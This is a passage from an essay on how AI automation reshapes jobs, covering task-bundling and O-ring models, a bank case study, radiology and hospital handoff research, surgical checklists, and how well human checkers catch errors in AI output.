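Deming's ratings describe occupations, so they can't show whether a particular person improves a team. Weidmann and Deming tested that in *Team Players* (2021). They measured how well participants solved problems alone, assigned each one at random to several teams, and predicted each team's result from its members' individual scores. Some people's teams consistently did better than predicted. These people scored higher on a test of reading emotions from photographs of people's eyes, but their IQs were no higher and their education and personality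 scores were no different. Social skill, measured by combining that test with the effect on teams, improved team performance about as much as IQ did.

The experiment illustrates the objection to task lists on a small scale. The researchers summed individual scores into a forecast, which missed a personal quality that showed up only when people worked together. But it was a laboratory exercise with short problems, and its evidence is about cooperation. Neither study shows whether socially skilled people catch more errors. The nearest labour-market evidence on evaluation is Gan's finding that occupations with high evaluation ratings grew faster, and he does not claim to know why.

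### Recorded without its connections

Some of what Orr saw is missing from any plausible list. But O*NET probably includes most of the integration work in an office job, as a statement or a rating. It doesn't record how one entry bears on another, which Lund and colleagues call the "connective tissue between items".

O*NET's entry for nurses lists "Monitor, record, and report symptoms or changes in patients' conditions" and "Modify patient treatment plans as indicated by patients' responses and conditions" as separate tasks, and a rater scores them separately. Yet the second depends on the first, as its wording suggests. Suppose a hospital uses the scores to decide to give the recording of symptoms to a monitoring system and leave the treatment plans with the nurse. Every task is still covered, but neither row records whether the nurse can still judge a plan well after she has stopped watching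 for symptoms.

The ratings have a similar gap. More than half of the respondents rated a nurse's errors as extremely serious, but that rating covers the whole job, including restocking supplies and helping with research. A hospital therefore can't use the rating to decide which of the 27 tasks most needs checking by a second person.

Omissions from a task database are easier to repair than lost connections between tasks. O*NET can add a line or a descriptor, as it is doing for digital collaboration, and an index of contextual performance would score helping and cooperating separately. But adding rows doesn't record how tasks connect, and dividing tasks more finely can remove some connections that the list now keeps. The line about administering medications and watching for side effects is a bundled statement of the kind Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga split up. It is also one of the few places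 in the entry where O*NET keeps an action and the check on it together. Splitting it would give raters two clearer tasks, but an employer could then assign giving the medications to one worker and watching for side effects to another.

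## Why the tasks in a job depend on one another

Several economists have modeled the connections between tasks that O*NET and the exposure scores leave out. Some multiply the tasks together instead of averaging them as a score would. Others ask why one person does a particular set of tasks.

### Multiplying the tasks

The economist Michael Kremer published the best-known of these models in 1993 and named it after the O-ring, the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. Imas explains in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* that when every step has to go well for the product to be worth anything, quality multiplies across the steps, so a worker who makes slightly fewer mistakes at each one is far more productive.

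Suppose each task has a quality between 0 and 1, and a job's output is the product of its task qualities. Ten tasks at 0.95 give an output of about 0.60. If one task falls to 0.50, output drops by almost half, to about 0.32. Average task quality falls only from 0.95 to 0.905, so a manager who watched the average would hardly notice the loss.

Tasks that combine in this way are quality complements, meaning that poor work on one lowers the value of good work on the others. Raising the quality of the weak task from 0.50 to 0.60 adds 0.063 to output when the other nine are at 0.95, but only 0.013 when they are at 0.80.

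Multiplication is an extreme assumption. A misplaced decimal point in the payment can ruin an insurance claim, but a clumsy sentence in the letter doesn't. The logic also weakens beyond a single job, because customers can go to another firm and firms can rearrange the work. According to the summary of an episode of the economics podcast empiricrafting on Kremer's paper and AI, substitution and reorganisation matter much more for the economy as a whole.

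### The focus effect

Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, applied Kremer's multiplication to one worker whose tasks a machine can take over. (Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, is not the Gan who scored O*NET's statements for execution and evaluation.) The worker has a fixed number of hours. In the version Imas sets out, she is equally good at every task and splits her time evenly among those she still does:

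quality of each task she does = a × h ÷ (n − k)

The worker's hours are h, the number of tasks in the job is n, the number the machine has taken over is k, and the quality the worker produces per hour is a. The machine does each of its tasks at a fixed quality, θ. Output is the product of the qualities of all the tasks.

The claims handler has four tasks: reading the claim, checking the cover, computing the payment and writing the letter. If she works eight hours and a is 1, she spends two hours on each task, each has a quality of 2, and output is 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16. The scale is arbitrary, and quality has no ceiling in this version. If the company then gives the letters to a machine that writes them exactly as well as she did, she has 2.67 hours for each of the other three tasks, and output rises to about 38. The whole gain comes from her extra time on those three tasks. Gans and Goldfarb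 call this the focus mechanism.

| Tasks the machine does | Her hours on each remaining task | Output if the machine matches her old quality (θ = 2) | Output if the machine is half as good (θ = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 16 | 16 |
| 1 | 2.67 | 38 | 19 |
| 2 | 4 | 64 | 16 |
| 3 | 8 | 64 | 8 |

A linear exposure score would rise in equal steps down the table, from 0 to 25, 50 and 75 percent, but with the better machine, output rises by 22, then by 26, then not at all. The scores also conflict with the last column, where handing over the first task raises output even though none of the tasks would count as exposed under the 2023 rubric, which allows no loss of quality.

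The value of automating one task also depends on which others the company has automated. Suppose each of the better machines costs 23 in the same units. Buying one would leave the company with about 15, less than the 16 it started with, but buying two would leave it with 18. Gans and Goldfarb therefore expect firms to adopt machines in bundles, even if the machines improve smoothly. A handler's job could then shrink from four tasks to two in a single step, and nobody would have a chance to see what she had stopped noticing after losing just one.

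Gans and Goldfarb conclude that linear exposure scores overstate how many workers machines will displace when tasks are complements. In the table, for example, the handler with three automated tasks scores 75 percent but produces four times as much as before. But a more productive worker can still lose her job. In Imas's example, ten workers each make one calculator a day and then become ten times as productive. If customers want no more calculators than before, the firm needs only one worker. Claims handling may resemble this case, because people don't have more accidents when insurers settle claims faster. Imas also points out that a firm has most to gain from automating a job's last remaining task, since only then does it save the whole wage.

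The model therefore implies that an exposure score alone can't support a forecast that a job will shrink, though it doesn't imply that the job will grow. In *The Last Ten Per Cent*, Gans still thinks exposure scores help identify which occupations to examine. He suggests asking six further questions about each occupation, including whether workers can use the freed time to do their remaining tasks better.

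### Why one person does several tasks

In the O-ring model, tasks affect each other only through the value of the final result. How well the handler judges a payment depends in the model on the hours she gives it, not on whether she read the claim herself. The model therefore can't explain what she did when she recognised the street. All four tasks were done perfectly on each of the two conflicting claims, so multiplying their qualities gives a perfect result for both.

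*Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle* (Garicano, Li and Wu, 2026) models how AI's effect on a job depends on the cost of separating its tasks. In the model, a job has two tasks, and AI can either help a person with one of them or do it alone while the person does the other. If the cost of separation is low, the bundle of tasks is weak, so AI takes over one task and the job narrows. Workers then lose out if demand for the product doesn't grow enough. If the cost is high, the bundle is strong, and AI improves the work while the person keeps the whole job.

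Briefly's *AI threatens jobs that can be 'unbundled'* quotes a paper that gives three reasons why separating a job's tasks can be expensive: one person must be liable for all of them, doing one task improves performance at another, or the tasks need a shared context.

In *The task is not the job*, Garicano uses accountants to illustrate liability, because they sign audits and carry the legal risk. A 2013 study put the probability of automating their occupation at 94 percent, but the US government now projects that employment of accountants and auditors will grow by 5 percent through 2034, while employment of the clerks who keep the ledgers will fall by 6 percent. These are projections, and they can't separate the effect of liability from the effect of accountants doing more difficult work than clerks.

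His example of one task improving another is a radiologist who reads a scan better after talking to the patient. *Workflows and Automation*, a working paper from Stanford's Digital Economy Lab, builds a model on this effect. In the model, workers keep doing some tasks that a machine could do, because the practice makes them better at tasks it can't do. Automating the first few tasks in a group linked like this therefore adds little or nothing to output. An insurer that reasoned this way might have the handler keep reading claims even after buying software that reads them perfectly well.

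Tasks can depend on one another because they share context. Autor and Thompson (2025), in *Expertise*, give the example of travel claims. Filing receipts takes no special skill, but professionals find it hard to delegate completely because only the traveller knows why she spent the money. Garicano writes that firms often can't tell in advance which tasks a customer will need. One of his co-authors visited a customer-service firm in Hangzhou that had used its own AI model for two years. A senior manager there said that separating the delicate parts of a conversation from the routine ones would require "frequent switches between the AI and human modes".

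Any of these reasons can lead an employer to keep a job whole, but some protect oversight better than others. Liability can keep a person in a job even when she no longer does the work. A company can have the handler sign two hundred claims a day that she has not read, and she will still be responsible for them. The effect of one task on another protects her judgment better, but only if her employer knows about it, and an employer who divides work according to a list of time savings has no reason to look for it. In a talk summarised in Markus' Academy's *Luis Garicano on AI and Messy Jobs* (2026), Garicano called unbundling the real threat to workers, because cheaper coordination could leave only shells of jobs.

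In the model in *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation* (Gans, 2026), a job's wage depends on its most expert task, so an employer wastes money by having an expert do simple work. But if the employer gives the simple work to someone else, that person has to reconstruct what the expert did. The boundaries between jobs settle where these two costs balance.

Suppose the claims handler earns $40 an hour, a clerk earns $20, and either can write a letter in half an hour. The letter costs $20 if the handler writes it. If the clerk first needs forty minutes to work out what the handler decided and why, the letter costs about $23, so the handler keeps the letters. If an AI summary cuts those forty minutes to ten, the clerk's letter costs about $13, and the company moves the letters to the clerk. The handler's job has changed, though the company hasn't automated any of her tasks. Gans makes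 the general point that AI can change how tasks are divided into jobs even if it only reduces the loss of context.

Like the clerk, an overseer who receives a finished claim from an AI system has to reconstruct the work before she can judge it. A summary reduces that work by including only what its writer thinks she needs to know. A summary of the second driver's claim would give the damage and the sum, and might well leave out the street.

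### One technology on two floors of a bank

Autor, Levy and Murnane (2002), in *Upstairs, Downstairs*, studied a large American bank they call Cabot Bank, where managers responded to one new technology by splitting jobs in one department and merging them in another. They conducted 25 interviews over fifteen months and watched people work for about ten hours in each department. In 1994 the bank started photographing cheques so that staff could view them on screen instead of passing the paper around, and it also bought software to read the amounts.

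The downstairs department processed ordinary deposits. Originally, one proof machine operator removed the staples, keyed in the amounts, checked that the cheques added up to the total on the deposit slip, and looked for the error if they didn't. Then software began reading the amounts on 57 percent of cheques, and managers divided the remaining work among three jobs. Some workers prepared the paper, others keyed in the amounts the software couldn't read, and "image balancers" only traced discrepancies. The number of workers needed per million cheques fell from 67 to 53.

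Upstairs, clerks dealt with the exceptions, such as overdrafts and requests to stop a payment. At first, different clerks handled each type. A customer who was short of cash might write a cheque and then ask the bank to stop it, and up to three clerks would each see part of what had happened. The bank could wrongly charge the customer both an overdraft fee and a stop-payment fee, and nobody in the department could explain the whole case to the branch. When managers asked what to change, the clerks proposed dividing the work by account, so that one person would see everything that happened on an account. The bank did this before the cheque images arrived, and the number of workers needed to handle 65,000 exceptions a day fell from 650 to 530. With the images, it fell to 470.

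The Boston Fed's *Upstairs, Downstairs* (2002), the authors' own summary, attributes the difference to how much the tasks depended on each other, which was a lot upstairs and not much downstairs. How errors were found probably mattered too. Downstairs, a computer could find faulty deposits by checking whether the cheques added up to the total on the slip, and a specialist could then trace the cause. Upstairs, a customer could pay twice even though each clerk had followed the rules, and there was no total that would reveal the mistake. The two drivers' claims had the same kind of fault.

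The bank case shows that error-catching can work as a separate job when a mechanical test reveals that an error exists. Even then, the bank recruited image balancers from its former proof machine operators, who had already shown they could solve such problems. The study doesn't cover where the next generation of balancers would learn to do this.

Upstairs, managers could train people to use the computers but had trouble teaching them to "see the whole picture". They began recruiting people with a record of solving problems, which favoured college graduates. Average pay rose from $10.64 to $13.50 an hour in constant dollars, but the department cut 180 positions, almost all of them held by people with only a high school education.

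The study is a rare before-and-after comparison of divided and undivided work, though it covers only one bank and relies on managers' figures. Autor and colleagues measured staffing and pay but don't report how many customers were wrongly charged before and after the change. They heard that some other banks had kept exceptions work divided by type after introducing the same technology, so the dependence between tasks didn't force banks to merge the jobs.

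### What the remaining work is worth

In the focus model, the tasks left to people become more valuable, but the history of computerisation suggests that this depends on which tasks are left. Autor and Thompson compared US occupations in 1980 and 2018, using changes in official task descriptions. Computers took over much of the simple bookkeeping that accounting clerks did and left the problem-solving. Accounting clerks' average pay rose from $13.07 to $18.17 an hour in real terms, and their number fell from 1.62 million to 1.11 million. Computers took over more of the expert work that inventory clerks did, such as flagging items priced below the government's support price, and left counting and stocking. Their average pay fell from $14.30 to $12.43, while their number rose from 0.54 million to 1.48 million.

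People do not always keep the judging when computers take over part of a job, as the example of the inventory clerks shows. The work they lost included checking, which computers could do because it followed explicit rules, and much of what remained was lifting.

Freund and Mann (2025, *Job Transformation, Specialization, and the Labor Market Effects of AI*) tried to estimate who gains and who loses when LLMs take over some of the tasks in a job. They grouped about 19,000 O*NET tasks into 38 kinds and had an LLM estimate what share of their time workers in each occupation spend on each kind. A single kind of task took up more than half of workers' time in only 2 percent of occupations.

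They also needed to know how good each worker was at each kind of task, which no survey records. They inferred this from the wages and job choices of people in a long-running US survey. In their example, economists write code and papers, while software engineers mainly write code. If someone has done both jobs, their engineering wage shows how skilled they are at coding, and their wage as an economist then shows how skilled they are at writing.

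In the resulting projection, office workers who specialise in processing information lose their advantage, leave for other jobs and earn less. Those who specialise in dealing with customers and coordinating stay and earn more, because they spend more time on what they do best. The largest gains go to people who move into these jobs after avoiding them because they were poor at the work that AI now does.

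This supports the view that coordination skill is valuable, but less strongly than it appears to. Freund and Mann assume that workers must do all the tasks in their occupation that machines haven't taken over, and that when a machine takes a task, the time spent on each of the others grows in proportion. These assumptions guarantee that people who are good at the remaining tasks gain relative to colleagues who were good at the automated ones. The data add estimates of how skills are distributed and how large the gains and losses would be. The projection also holds the prices of what occupations produce fixed, though Freund and Mann have since developed a general-equilibrium version in which prices and wages respond to each other.

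### What the models assume about the worker who stays

If tasks are complements, a company that automates most of a job should care more than before about how well a person does the rest. This gives the company an economic reason to pay overseers well, apart from any concern for safety, though valuing their judgment more doesn't improve it.

In the focus model, the worker's ability, a, is the quality she produces per hour, and it stays the same whichever tasks are automated. In the four-task example, automating the letters raised output from 16 to 38. If she also became 25 percent less effective at the other three tasks, because writing to claimants had kept her alert to what they were saying, output would fall back to 16. *Workflows and Automation* allows for this kind of effect, but Gans and Goldfarb's basic model does not. How quickly people lose skill after handing over a task is an empirical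 question.

An experiment with radiologists suggests that workers can make poorer use of what they know even while they are still doing the task. *Does AI Crowd Out Context?*, a working paper from the business school INSEAD, reports how radiologists evaluated chest X-rays with or without an AI's predictions and the patient's clinical history, which the AI had not seen. Without the AI, the history helped them most in the cases where it was worth most. When the AI's prediction was displayed beside the history, this relationship reversed. Under the bundle models, the machine should supply precision and the person should supply context, but this division of labour can fail because people make less use of the context when they can see the machine's answer.

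The focus effect also requires workers to spend the freed time on their remaining tasks. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed nearly 400 radiologists and over 100,000 scans while a hospital system introduced AI that looks for blood clots in the lungs. Diagnostic speed stayed the same, while the number of scans each radiologist read per month nearly doubled. The radiologists rejected 30 percent of the AI's positive findings at first and 12 percent by the second year. Patient mortality didn't change, which is evidence against a large loss of quality. The rejection rate could have fallen because the radiologists learned when the AI was right or because they stopped looking as hard, and the rate alone can't distinguish between the two. Either way, the hospitals seem to have used the AI to read more scans rather than to spend longer on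 each one.

The cases left to people may also be harder than the ones the machine handles. *The Last Human Gate* (2026), a paper about automating reviews that end with a person's approval, points out that a high success rate on routine cases doesn't show how much work the exceptions take. In 1998, for example, Cabot Bank needed 148 workers to process 2.8 million cheques a night, and 470 for every 65,000 exceptions. A machine that handled every ordinary cheque perfectly would have left most of that labour in place.

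The O-ring formula represents error-catching poorly. It multiplies qualities between 0 and 1, so nothing can make up for a weak task, and adding a checking task with a quality below 1 lowers the result. In practice, a person who catches a mistake sends the work back and somebody repairs it. In the earlier example, nine tasks at 0.95 and one at 0.50 gave an output of 0.32. If someone caught and corrected four-fifths of the failures in the weak task, its quality would rise to 0.90 and output to about 0.57. Making the other nine tasks flawless would raise output only to 0.50.

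## Handoffs and checkpoints when work is divided

An employer who divides work has to decide where to put checkpoints, at which a person examines the work for mistakes before it goes on. The employer also has to decide how each person will learn what happened before a handoff, in which one person or machine passes unfinished work to another. Checkpoints and handoffs both take time, and a recent economic model shows how a firm that tries to save this time can end up with fewer checkpoints as it uses more AI.

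### One check for several steps

Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, treat production as a sequence of steps that all have to go right. In their example, a data scientist defines a business question, fetches the data, builds the analysis, drafts a report and presents the findings. She can do a step by hand, or have AI do it and check the result before going on. She can also ask AI for the report and let it fetch the data and build the analysis itself. Those three steps then form a chain, in which AI feeds its output from each step into the next and she reads only the report.

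A step done by hand takes a fixed time. If AI does the step, she spends some time requesting and checking each attempt, and repeats this until an attempt succeeds, so a step that AI gets right half the time costs her two checks on average. For a chain of n steps:

expected time = time to check the last step once ÷ (q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ)

Each q is the probability that AI gets that step right. Lengthening a chain of AI steps makes an attempt more likely to fail, but each check still takes the same time. For example, checking a report takes the same effort whether AI only wrote it or also did the analysis. If a person does a step in the middle herself, she breaks the chain and creates another checkpoint.

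This can lead a firm to give AI a step that a person does better. Demirer and colleagues work through a case with three steps, with times that we can read as minutes:

| Step | By hand | One AI attempt and check | AI succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 25 | 25 | 95% |
| Second | 6 | 3.5 | 30% |
| Third | 8 | 4 | 90% |

If the firm decided on each step separately, a person would do the first two and AI would do the third, which takes 35.4 minutes in all. Having AI do all three in a chain takes 4 ÷ (0.95 × 0.3 × 0.9), or 15.6 minutes. The fastest arrangement therefore gives AI a step that it fails 70 percent of the time, and nobody looks at that step's output.

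A small improvement in AI can also abruptly remove a person from a step. In a two-step example, the worker does the hard step herself and checks AI's work on the easy one until AI quality reaches about 0.92 on a scale that ends at 1. Beyond that point the firm chains the steps, so AI does both and the worker sees only the output of the easy one, even though AI still fails the hard step more than half the time.

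The order of the steps also matters. Two workflows can contain the same four steps, two of them fairly easy for AI. If the easy steps alternate with hard ones, the firm uses no AI and the work takes 28 minutes. If the easy steps are next to each other, AI does both with one check and the work takes about 24 minutes. Both workflows would get the same exposure score.

### Where one job ends and the next begins

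Over a longer period the firm can also divide the steps among different workers. Demirer and colleagues assume that a worker's wage rises with all the skills her job requires, even though she uses only some of them at any moment. For example, a university pays a professor her full rate even while she wipes the board. Splitting jobs avoids this waste, but each split adds a handoff, and one worker must spend time putting the work in a form the next can use.

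A finished design or a signed-off specification is easier to hand off than half-done work. In one example with three tasks, having one worker do everything costs 30, while giving each task to a different worker would cost 9 if handoffs were free. With realistic handoffs, the cheapest arrangement gives the first two tasks to one worker and the third to another, because the handoff between the first two is slow.

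AI can shift this balance in either direction. It can make work easier to split by summarising it for the next person, or make it easier to give one worker several tasks by taking over the skilled part of a task. Demirer and colleagues don't predict whether jobs will become broader or narrower.

In the model, a step inside a chain requires no human skill because no person handles it. This matters for oversight because the firm needs someone who can judge the final report but has no reason to pay for knowledge of how to fetch the data.

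### Signs of chaining in current AI use

The model requires the order of the steps, which O*NET doesn't record. Demirer and colleagues had GPT-5-mini, an OpenAI model, put each occupation's tasks in a plausible order. They also used a catalogue of business processes from APQC, a benchmarking organisation whose members list activities such as procurement in the order people do them. The catalogue provided 13,482 steps in 525 groups of processes. They matched each APQC step to the nearest O*NET task, and Anthropic's data on Claude conversations indicated which O*NET tasks people already do with AI.

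They first tested whether steps done with AI come in runs. The average run was 1.45 steps long in O*NET and 1.16 in the APQC processes, longer than in 1,000 random reshufflings of each. Even so, most runs were a single step.

Next they compared similar tasks in different occupations. A task was 11 percentage points more likely to be done with AI if the task just before it was, and the same held for the task just after. The difference shrank to between 4 and 6 points when they compared tasks within the same family of occupations or the same kind of activity. Tasks two places away made almost no difference.

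The third test examined whether, for a given share of exposed steps, a process uses less AI when those steps are far apart. In the APQC data it did. In O*NET the effect was too small to distinguish from zero, although an earlier draft, *The Economic Impacts of Generative AI on the Structure of Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2025), had reported substantially less AI use in such occupations. The researchers suggest that the effect appears where people recorded the order of the steps and not where a language model guessed it. That is reasonable, but the APQC result also has a weakness, since only 4 percent of the steps there counted as done with AI after the matching.

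These tests support the idea that neighbouring steps matter, but they are weaker evidence of chains in the strict sense, because the data combine conversations from many users. Two adjacent tasks can both count as done with AI even if everyone who used Claude for them checked each result separately. The tests also did not measure how many errors got through.

### If the check can miss errors

In the model, the worker repeats an attempt until it succeeds, so she has to recognise every failure. A longer chain requires more attempts but never produces a wrong report.

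Suppose instead that she catches nine bad attempts in ten. In the three-step example, AI gets the whole chain right in about 26 percent of attempts. She accepts all of these and a tenth of the rest, which is another 7 percent of attempts. About 22 percent of the results she accepts are then wrong. If she did the first two steps herself without error and used AI only for the third, the figure would be about 1 percent. The chain would also take less time than before, 12 minutes instead of 15.6, because she would accept some wrong results instead of retrying. A company that tracked only her time would mistake this for a gain in productivity.

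Demirer and colleagues note that a longer chain could take longer to check, but that firms would still form chains as long as the extra checking took less time than the added step would take on its own. This accounts for checking time, but a check at the end of a long chain may also catch fewer errors.

A hypothetical job with three steps shows how much this could matter. Each step goes wrong 5 percent of the time. A check catches 60 percent of the errors in the step it follows, but only 30 percent of those from earlier steps. The table gives the errors left per 1,000 jobs.

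| Where the error arose | Errors made | One final check | A check after each step | The same, if later checks also catch 30% of older errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | 50 | 35 | 20 | 10 |
| Step 2 | 50 | 35 | 20 | 14 |
| Step 3 | 50 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Total | 150 | 90 | 60 | 44 |

With one final check, about 9 errors per 100 jobs get through. With a check after every step, about 6 get through, or a little over 4 if later checks also catch some of the errors that earlier ones missed. Each further step in the chain would add 3.5 errors per 100 jobs with one final check, and at most 2 with a check after every step.

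Those 2,000 extra checks per 1,000 jobs catch 30 more errors, or 46 on the more generous assumption. At five minutes a check, catching each of the 30 takes about five and a half hours. Most people would spend that long to prevent a wrong dose of a drug, but hardly anyone would to prevent a misspelt heading.

The result depends on the assumed gap between 60 and 30 percent. That gap is plausible where a later step hides the evidence of an error. If AI drops every customer without a postcode while fetching the data, the charts in the report still look normal, and the data scientist would have to go back to the data to see that anyone is missing. But some errors are easier to see at the end. A mistake that counts sales twice may be invisible in a table of a million rows but obvious in a report that shows double the company's known revenue. If a final check catches more than 60 percent of earlier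 errors, it does better than three checks that each cover one step. A firm could therefore test whether it can safely remove a checkpoint by planting errors at different steps and counting how many the final reader finds.

### What gets lost at a handoff

In the model, a handoff takes time but loses nothing. Hospitals are a good place to test this, because doctors hand over their patients at the end of every shift.

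In *Changes in Medical Errors after Implementation of a Handoff Program* (2014), Starmer and colleagues studied 10,740 admissions at nine paediatric training programmes in the United States and Canada. They counted errors for six months before and six months after teaching trainee doctors a standard way of handing over patients. Reviewers classified the incidents without knowing which period they came from. Medical errors fell by 23 percent, from 24.5 to 18.8 per 100 admissions, and preventable adverse events fell by 30 percent, from 4.7 to 3.3. Unpreventable adverse events hardly changed, so the patients had probably not just become easier to treat. The handoffs took no longer than before.

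The doctors followed a mnemonic, I-PASS, whose parts are a fair guide to what a handoff can lose. *Addition of CORES to the I-PASS Handoff* lists them as illness severity, patient summary, action items, situational awareness and contingency planning, and synthesis by receiver. Action items are closest to a task list. Three others cover how worried to be about the patient, what brought her to the hospital, and what might go wrong overnight. In the last part, the incoming doctor repeats the handoff in her own words so the outgoing doctor can catch misunderstandings.

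The study had no control group, and errors fell significantly at only six of the nine hospitals. The programme also included training and observation by senior doctors, so the mnemonic may not explain all of the improvement. *I-PASS-Based Handoff Pilot in a High-Volume Urban Hospital* describes the benefits as clear for trainees but leaves open whether they last among experienced physicians. *Sustained Improvement in Quality of Patient Handoffs After Orthopaedic Surgery I-PASS Intervention* (Stenquist, Yeung et al., 2022) evaluated 705 electronic handoffs. Eight of nine handoff elements were still better after 18 months, but readmissions and complications such as urinary infections did not change significantly. Many of these outcomes have little to do with what one doctor tells another, so they are an insensitive measure of handoff quality.

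A large randomised trial of surgical training gives little support to the idea that having fewer handoffs prevents harm from lost information. *National Cluster-Randomized Trial of Duty-Hour Flexibility in Surgical Training* (Bilimoria et al., 2016) allowed some of 117 programmes to let trainees work longer shifts, partly to reduce handoffs. Death or serious complications affected 9.1 percent of patients in those programmes and 9.0 percent in the others. Fatigue, which AI systems don't have, may have offset the benefit of fewer handoffs. But the trial and I-PASS together suggest that improving a handoff can do more than avoiding it.

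Better handoffs don't help much when the plan itself is wrong. In *No Workflow Can Ever Be Enough* (2017), Retelny, Bernstein and Valentine studied this problem in crowdsourcing, where a client splits a project into small tasks for people hired online. They followed 22 workers in six teams building websites from a fixed workflow. The workflow helped the workers coordinate, but it often stopped them from changing the plan when they discovered something its author had not foreseen. For example, a worker who receives an unworkable design is expected to finish the assigned task and has no authority to change the design.

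The evidence is six case studies with no comparison team, so it shows how a fixed workflow gets in the way but not how often. It fits Strauss's observation in hospitals that people learn the full list of tasks only when they look back. In *Flash Organizations* (2017), the same group of researchers gave online workers roles in a temporary organisation and let them change its structure as they went. Three such organisations finished open-ended projects, including an app for ambulance crews. That work was also divided among strangers working remotely, so division alone does not explain the trouble with the websites. The workers also needed the authority to change how the work was divided.

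### How division helps the checker

Dividing work can also make errors easier to find, because a smaller piece is easier to examine closely. In *Best Kept Secrets of Peer Code Review* (2006), Jason Cohen analysed 2,500 reviews at the technology company Cisco, where programmers read each other's code before using it. Reviewers found far fewer defects per line when they had more than a few hundred lines to read. Cohen's company sells code review software, and large changes may contain fewer defects per line to begin with, but the finding matches what most programmers say about reviewing very large changes.

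Dividing work also lets an employer have it checked by someone who did not do it. People rereading their own work tend to repeat the assumption that caused the mistake. Bernstein and colleagues used separate checkers in *Soylent* (2010), a word processor that sent editing jobs to online workers. About 30 percent of the answers to open-ended requests were poor, so the researchers split each job into three stages: some workers marked the passages that needed work, others rewrote them, and a third group voted out the bad rewrites. Workers could not vote on paragraphs they had rewritten. The researchers measured the quality, cost and waiting time of this staged editing, but did not compare it with asking similar workers to do the whole job at once.

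The maker and the checker may also need different abilities. Demirer and colleagues, in their 2025 draft, cite the record producer Rick Rubin, who told an interviewer that he has no technical ability and that artists pay him for his confidence in his taste. If judging is a separate ability, a firm can give it to people who could never have done the work. But Rubin had listened to a great deal of music, and it isn't obvious that someone could judge an insurance payment on the same basis.

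Finally, dividing a process makes it clear who is responsible for each part. If one person computes payments and another approves them, an auditor can find out who let a wrong payment through, and both people know this. When five people share a job loosely, each can assume that someone else has checked. But when people are responsible only for their own parts, nobody is responsible for the gaps between them. The two drivers' claims from earlier sections could pass through a process with a named person responsible for every step, and each person could show that she had done her part correctly.

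### Checklists

A checklist breaks checking into small items and can name who confirms each one. The World Health Organization's surgical checklist has 19 items, which the team goes through in three stages: before anaesthesia, before the first incision and before the patient leaves the operating theatre.

*A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population* (Haynes et al., 2009) compared 3,733 operations before the checklist was introduced with 3,955 afterwards, at eight hospitals in cities as different as Seattle and New Delhi. Deaths fell from 1.5 to 0.8 percent, and complications from 11.0 to 7.0 percent. These effects are very large for a checklist, and they come from a before-and-after comparison in hospitals that had volunteered and knew that researchers were watching.

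Ontario then had its hospitals adopt surgical checklists. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach and colleagues, 2014) compared the three months before each hospital began using a checklist with the three months after, covering more than 200,000 operations at 101 hospitals. The rate of death within 30 days fell from 0.71 to 0.65 percent and the complication rate from 3.86 to 3.82 percent, but neither change was statistically significant.

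The patient safety expert Lucian Leape argued in an editorial that the failure in Ontario was most likely due to teams not really using the checklist, though hospitals reported almost complete compliance. Ontario's hospitals were also safer to begin with, so they had less to gain, and three months is a short time to change how surgeons and nurses talk to each other. *Effect of the World Health Organization Checklist on Patient Outcomes* (Haugen and colleagues, 2015) reports a randomised study that gives some support to Leape's view. Surgical departments at two Norwegian hospitals adopted the checklist in random order, and complications fell from 19.9 to 11.5 percent. Together, these results suggest that the checklist helps teams who use it properly, but that ordering hospitals to adopt it doesn't make teams do so. Similarly, a rule that a person must approve an AI's output may not make that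 person check it properly.

### Errors inside a unit and errors between units

A check on one unit of work compares the output with what that unit should contain. It can find a wrong sum, a missing signature, a clause the policy doesn't cover or an antibiotic that nobody gave. It works best when the standard is set before the check begins. Dividing the work probably helps catch such errors, since each checker has less to read and knows what to look for.

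Other errors lie in how the units fit together, so checking each unit more carefully won't reveal them. Two correct pieces can conflict, as when the data scientist's AI fetches sales by calendar year and compares them with a budget set by financial year. A piece of work can be left undone because two people each believe the other is doing it. Or a unit can meet a specification that someone's later discovery has made obsolete, as happened to the crowd workers.

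The three-step calculation left out mismatches between steps that are each correct. Suppose some jobs also contain a mismatch, that three checkers each see only their own step and so catch none of these, and that one person reading the finished work catches 30 percent. The single final check then lets through fewer errors in total only if more than 100 in every 1,000 jobs contain a mismatch. Below that rate, three separate checks are better, and adding a fourth person who reads the whole would be better still.

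Once somebody has thought of a kind of error between units, checking for it can sometimes become a unit of work itself. A bank can compare the total of the cheques with the deposit slip, and an insurer can have software compare every new claim with the old ones. Finding mismatches that nobody has described yet requires a person who has seen more than one of the units. The surgical checklist includes a step for finding them. Before the incision, the surgeon, the anaesthetist and the nurses each say aloud what worries them about the patient. A team can tick that item without having the conversation, and the hospital's compliance figures will be the same.

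## What a person needs to catch an AI's mistake

The three-step example assumed that the checker caught 60 percent of the errors in the step she examined and 30 percent of the errors left from earlier steps. Whether overseers need integration skill depends on what determines the real percentages. If a checker needs only subject knowledge and enough time, an employer can divide the work in any way and still find good overseers. But if she also relies on what she knows about the surrounding work, dividing it deprives her of some of that knowledge.

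### Hits, false alarms and sensitivity

To catch a mistake, an overseer gets evidence, judges from it how likely it is that something is wrong, compares that likelihood with a threshold, and acts if it is high enough. Gaube and colleagues describe oversight as a similar loop of monitoring, assessing risk, deciding and intervening. They treat monitoring as signal detection, the psychologists' term for telling a signal from background noise.

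The claims handler could have missed the two conflicting accident reports at any of these steps. She might never have seen the second file, or she might have seen both and taken the shared street for a coincidence. She might have been suspicious, but not enough to delay a customer's payment, or she might have lacked the authority to delay it.

Researchers score such judgments with two numbers. The hit rate is the share of faulty outputs that a reviewer flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of sound outputs that she flags. The hit rate alone is misleading, because a reviewer who rejects everything scores 100 percent. Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", combines the two:

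d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z turns a percentage into a position on the standard bell curve. Fifty percent maps to 0, the middle of the curve, and 5 percent maps to −1.645. A reviewer who finds half of the errors and wrongly flags 5 percent of the sound work therefore has a d′ of 0 − (−1.645), or about 1.64. A reviewer who flags faulty and sound work equally often has a d′ of 0.

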